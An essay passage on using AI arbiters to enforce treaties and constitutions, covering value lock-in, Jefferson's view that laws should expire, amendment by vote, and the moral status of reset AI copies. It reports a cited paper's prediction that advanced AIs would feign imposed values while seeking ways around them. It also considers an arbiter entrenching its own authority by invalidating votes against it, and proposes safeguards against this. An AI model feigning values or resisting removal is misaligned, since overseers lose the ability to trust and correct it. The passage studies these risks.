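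The arbiter could refer the question to the two governments, but someone must decide whether the swarm is legal in the meantime. Arden has no reason to agree to a ban if the swarm is legal by default, and Belmar has no reason to agree to allow it if it is banned by default. The countries should therefore choose the default when they sign, before either knows who will build the new weapon. Maas and Olasunkanmi suggest that treaties for AI agents could be much longer than usual and include rules for technologies that don't exist yet. For example, the treaty could ban any system able to kill 1,000 people in a day, although Arden might get around this by building several systems that could each kill 999.

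### Mistakes that nobody can correct

The economist Robin Hanson, in *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, describes value lock-in as when "the values that control actions stop changing". That would be welcome if the values were right, but *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) argues that people can never specify everything they want at any one time. In a hypothetical case, an AI system designed in 2026 might give too little weight to the interests of digital minds, and might be too entrenched to change if people recognized the mistake in 2050. The drafters of the US Constitution made a similar mistake when they forbade any amendment before 1808 that would let Congress ban the import of slaves.

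*The Specification Trap* (2025) adds that fixed principles can stop fitting the world they are meant to govern, because words like "harm" come to mean something different in practice. An arbiter that uses judgment would cope better than one that applies rigid rules. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) notes that Anthropic's latest constitution for Claude favours judgment partly for this reason. But good judgment about new facts doesn't correct old values, so a slaveholder from 1787 could understand the modern economy perfectly and still want slaves.

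Max Planck suggested that science often advances because older scientists die and younger ones replace them. MacAskill thinks morality may advance in the same way, and he worries about losing this source of improvement. An arbiter that outlived every generation would remove some of the pressure to change. However, people who fear that fascists might one day take power could think it reckless not to make their own values permanent, and fascists could use the same argument to make theirs permanent.

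Lock-in could begin with a short-lived arrangement. In MacAskill's example, leaders secure their power for ten years, use that time to secure another 20, and then use those 20 to secure 40. He calls this "lock-in escape velocity". For the lock-in to last indefinitely, the chance of failure per term would also have to fall. If it stayed at 10%, the leaders would have less than an even chance of completing seven terms, or 1,270 years. If it started at 10% and halved with each term, they would have about an 81% chance of never losing power.

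*Against Coercion* (2026) doubts that imposed values would last. It predicts that advanced systems would pretend to hold them while looking for ways around them, and argues for AIs that share human values and expect people to respect their autonomy in return. The prediction is too confident about systems that nobody has built, and it applies less to an arbiter of roughly human ability that other systems supervise. But the paper does raise a real choice for founders, between an arbiter that is forced to uphold a constitution and one that upholds it out of conviction. The second might be more loyal, but it might also change its mind.

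Whoever sets up the arbiter may gain more power than the text suggests. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* predicts that the governing board of the first AGI project would, by default, have the final say wherever the AI's constitution was unclear or needed changing. The people who choose which of the founders' records the arbiter learns from also have power, though it is less obvious. James Madison took the fullest notes at the convention that drafted the US Constitution, and he revised them for decades. An arbiter that used those notes to infer what the delegates wanted would partly be learning what Madison wanted them to have said.

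### How long the dead may rule

Madison's friend Thomas Jefferson thought that no founders should have such lasting influence. In *Letter from Thomas Jefferson to James Madison (1789)*, he argued that the earth belongs "in usufruct to the living", meaning that each generation may use it but may not burden the next. From French mortality tables, he calculated that half of the adults alive at any moment would be dead in 18 years and eight months. He concluded that every law and constitution expires after about 19 years, because the majority that made it is gone, and that enforcing it for longer is "an act of force and not of right".

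Jefferson's time limit on constitutions depends on people dying. A stored copy of the founders' views presumably wouldn't extend it, because the copy records what a majority wanted but doesn't keep that majority alive. But if medicine ended ageing, the founders could stay in the majority indefinitely.

Jefferson also considered the objection that later generations can simply repeal a law they dislike. He replied that factions, bribery and unequal representation often prevent a majority from getting its way. American history supports him. An amendment to the Constitution needs the approval of three-quarters of the states, so 13 states can block one, and the 13 smallest contain less than 5% of the population. Partly for this reason, much constitutional change has come from judges reinterpreting the text. An arbiter that held to the founders' reading would prevent such change, so a country that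 appointed one ought to make formal amendment easier.

In *The Earth Belongs to the Living*, Wurman summarizes Madison's reply that the improvements made by the dead, such as the Constitution, create a debt for the living who benefit from them. If the weapons treaty gave Arden and Belmar fifty years of peace, their citizens would surely owe its negotiators some respect, but they wouldn't necessarily have to accept the negotiators' views on drone swarms.

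Expiry dates may make treaties easier to agree on, but they also cause problems. The Antarctic Treaty of 1959 provided for a review after 30 years, and Moorhouse thinks this may have made agreement possible, because the signatories didn't know how valuable Antarctic resources would turn out to be. But if Arden and Belmar knew that their treaty would lapse in 2056, both might start an arms race in 2050 to strengthen their bargaining positions.

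The law limits private founders too. Under the traditional English and American rule against perpetuities, a trust can't leave the eventual ownership of property undecided for more than 21 years after the death of someone who was alive when the trust began. Many American states have since relaxed or abolished the rule. Charities can last forever, but courts can change their purposes when the original ones become impossible or pointless. Francis Jackson of Boston left money in his will to help turn public opinion against slavery. By 1867 slavery had been abolished and his relatives wanted the money, but the highest court in Massachusetts directed it to the education of freed slaves.

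An AI arbiter that knew Jackson's mind might have made the same decision, perhaps with better evidence. The judges' advantage was that they lived among the people their decision affected and would soon be replaced by other judges.

### Stable except towards a vote

A founder could try to create an institution that lasts but can still change. *AGI and Lock-in* suggests one that changes only through a few sources it endorses, such as democratic votes or moral reflection. Its arbiter would resist bribes, coups and drift. *Living constitutions* (2026) proposes something similar for AI models, in which commitments to human rights and democratic values stay relatively fixed and the public can revise more practical provisions.

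The arbiter then has to decide what counts as a valid vote. Suppose a constitution lets 60% of "persons" amend it. The country has 10 million human adults and 30 million copies of an AI system, and a proposed amendment would give the copies half of all public land. Every copy votes in favour, along with 30% of the humans. The amendment has 82.5% approval if the copies are persons and 30% if they aren't, so the result depends on how the arbiter interprets "persons". The country can't settle that question by a vote, because it would first have to know who could take part.

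A series of valid votes can also reach a result that the founders would not have accepted. If 60% of voters lower the threshold for amendments to a bare majority, 51% can later repeal the ban on torture. The founders could prevent this by requiring any change to the voting rules to win 80% in two votes held several years apart. But if they don't think of this beforehand, the arbiter has to guess whether they would have objected.

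Reflection is harder to verify because there is nothing to count. Suppose citizens spend a year discussing an old right with AI advisers, and 90% decide that it has become harmful. This could be moral progress or skilful manipulation. Moorhouse faces the same problem when he considers cancelling unwise agreements between rivals. Someone has to settle who decides, by what standard, and whether the parties made a mistake at the time or merely regret the outcome. A country could require independent advisers, open debate and a second round with different advisers. These precautions would catch crude manipulation, but someone would still have to judge whether the advisers were independent.

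Even so, this is an improvement on fixing the values themselves. People who disagree about a right can often agree on whether officials counted the ballots honestly, and most votes raise no deep question about who is a person. Doubtful votes are more worrying, especially if they concern the arbiter's own powers. *Living constitutions* asks who should have custody of a constitution once it exists. For doubtful votes, it should not be the arbiter, and a court of living people could rule on them instead.

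Founders could also make the rule last longer than the arbiter's authority to interpret it. Forethought's *Better Futures* proposes "explicitly temporary commitments". The ban on weapons could continue indefinitely, while the arbiter's authority would lapse every 19 years unless both countries renewed it. If they disputed the renewal, human judges would take over and the ban would stay in force, so the arbiter could not keep its power by ruling that a vote against it was invalid.

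### Restarting a mind that may have interests

Keeping an arbiter unchanged may also wrong it. *AGI and Lock-in* acknowledges that repeatedly resetting a human mind would raise severe ethical problems, and that AI systems could also be moral patients, meaning beings whose interests matter for their own sake. An institution that started ten fresh copies for each of 50 hard cases a year would create and shut down 50,000 minds in a century, and each might learn before its shutdown that everyone it remembered had died.

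Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman reply that what harms an AI may differ a lot from what harms a person, and that people might be able to design minds that this treatment doesn't harm. They may be right, but nobody yet has a reliable way to check whether a particular design achieves this. If the founders had stored the arbiter to protect the rights of all persons, one of its copies might reasonably ask whether the other nine copies count as persons too.
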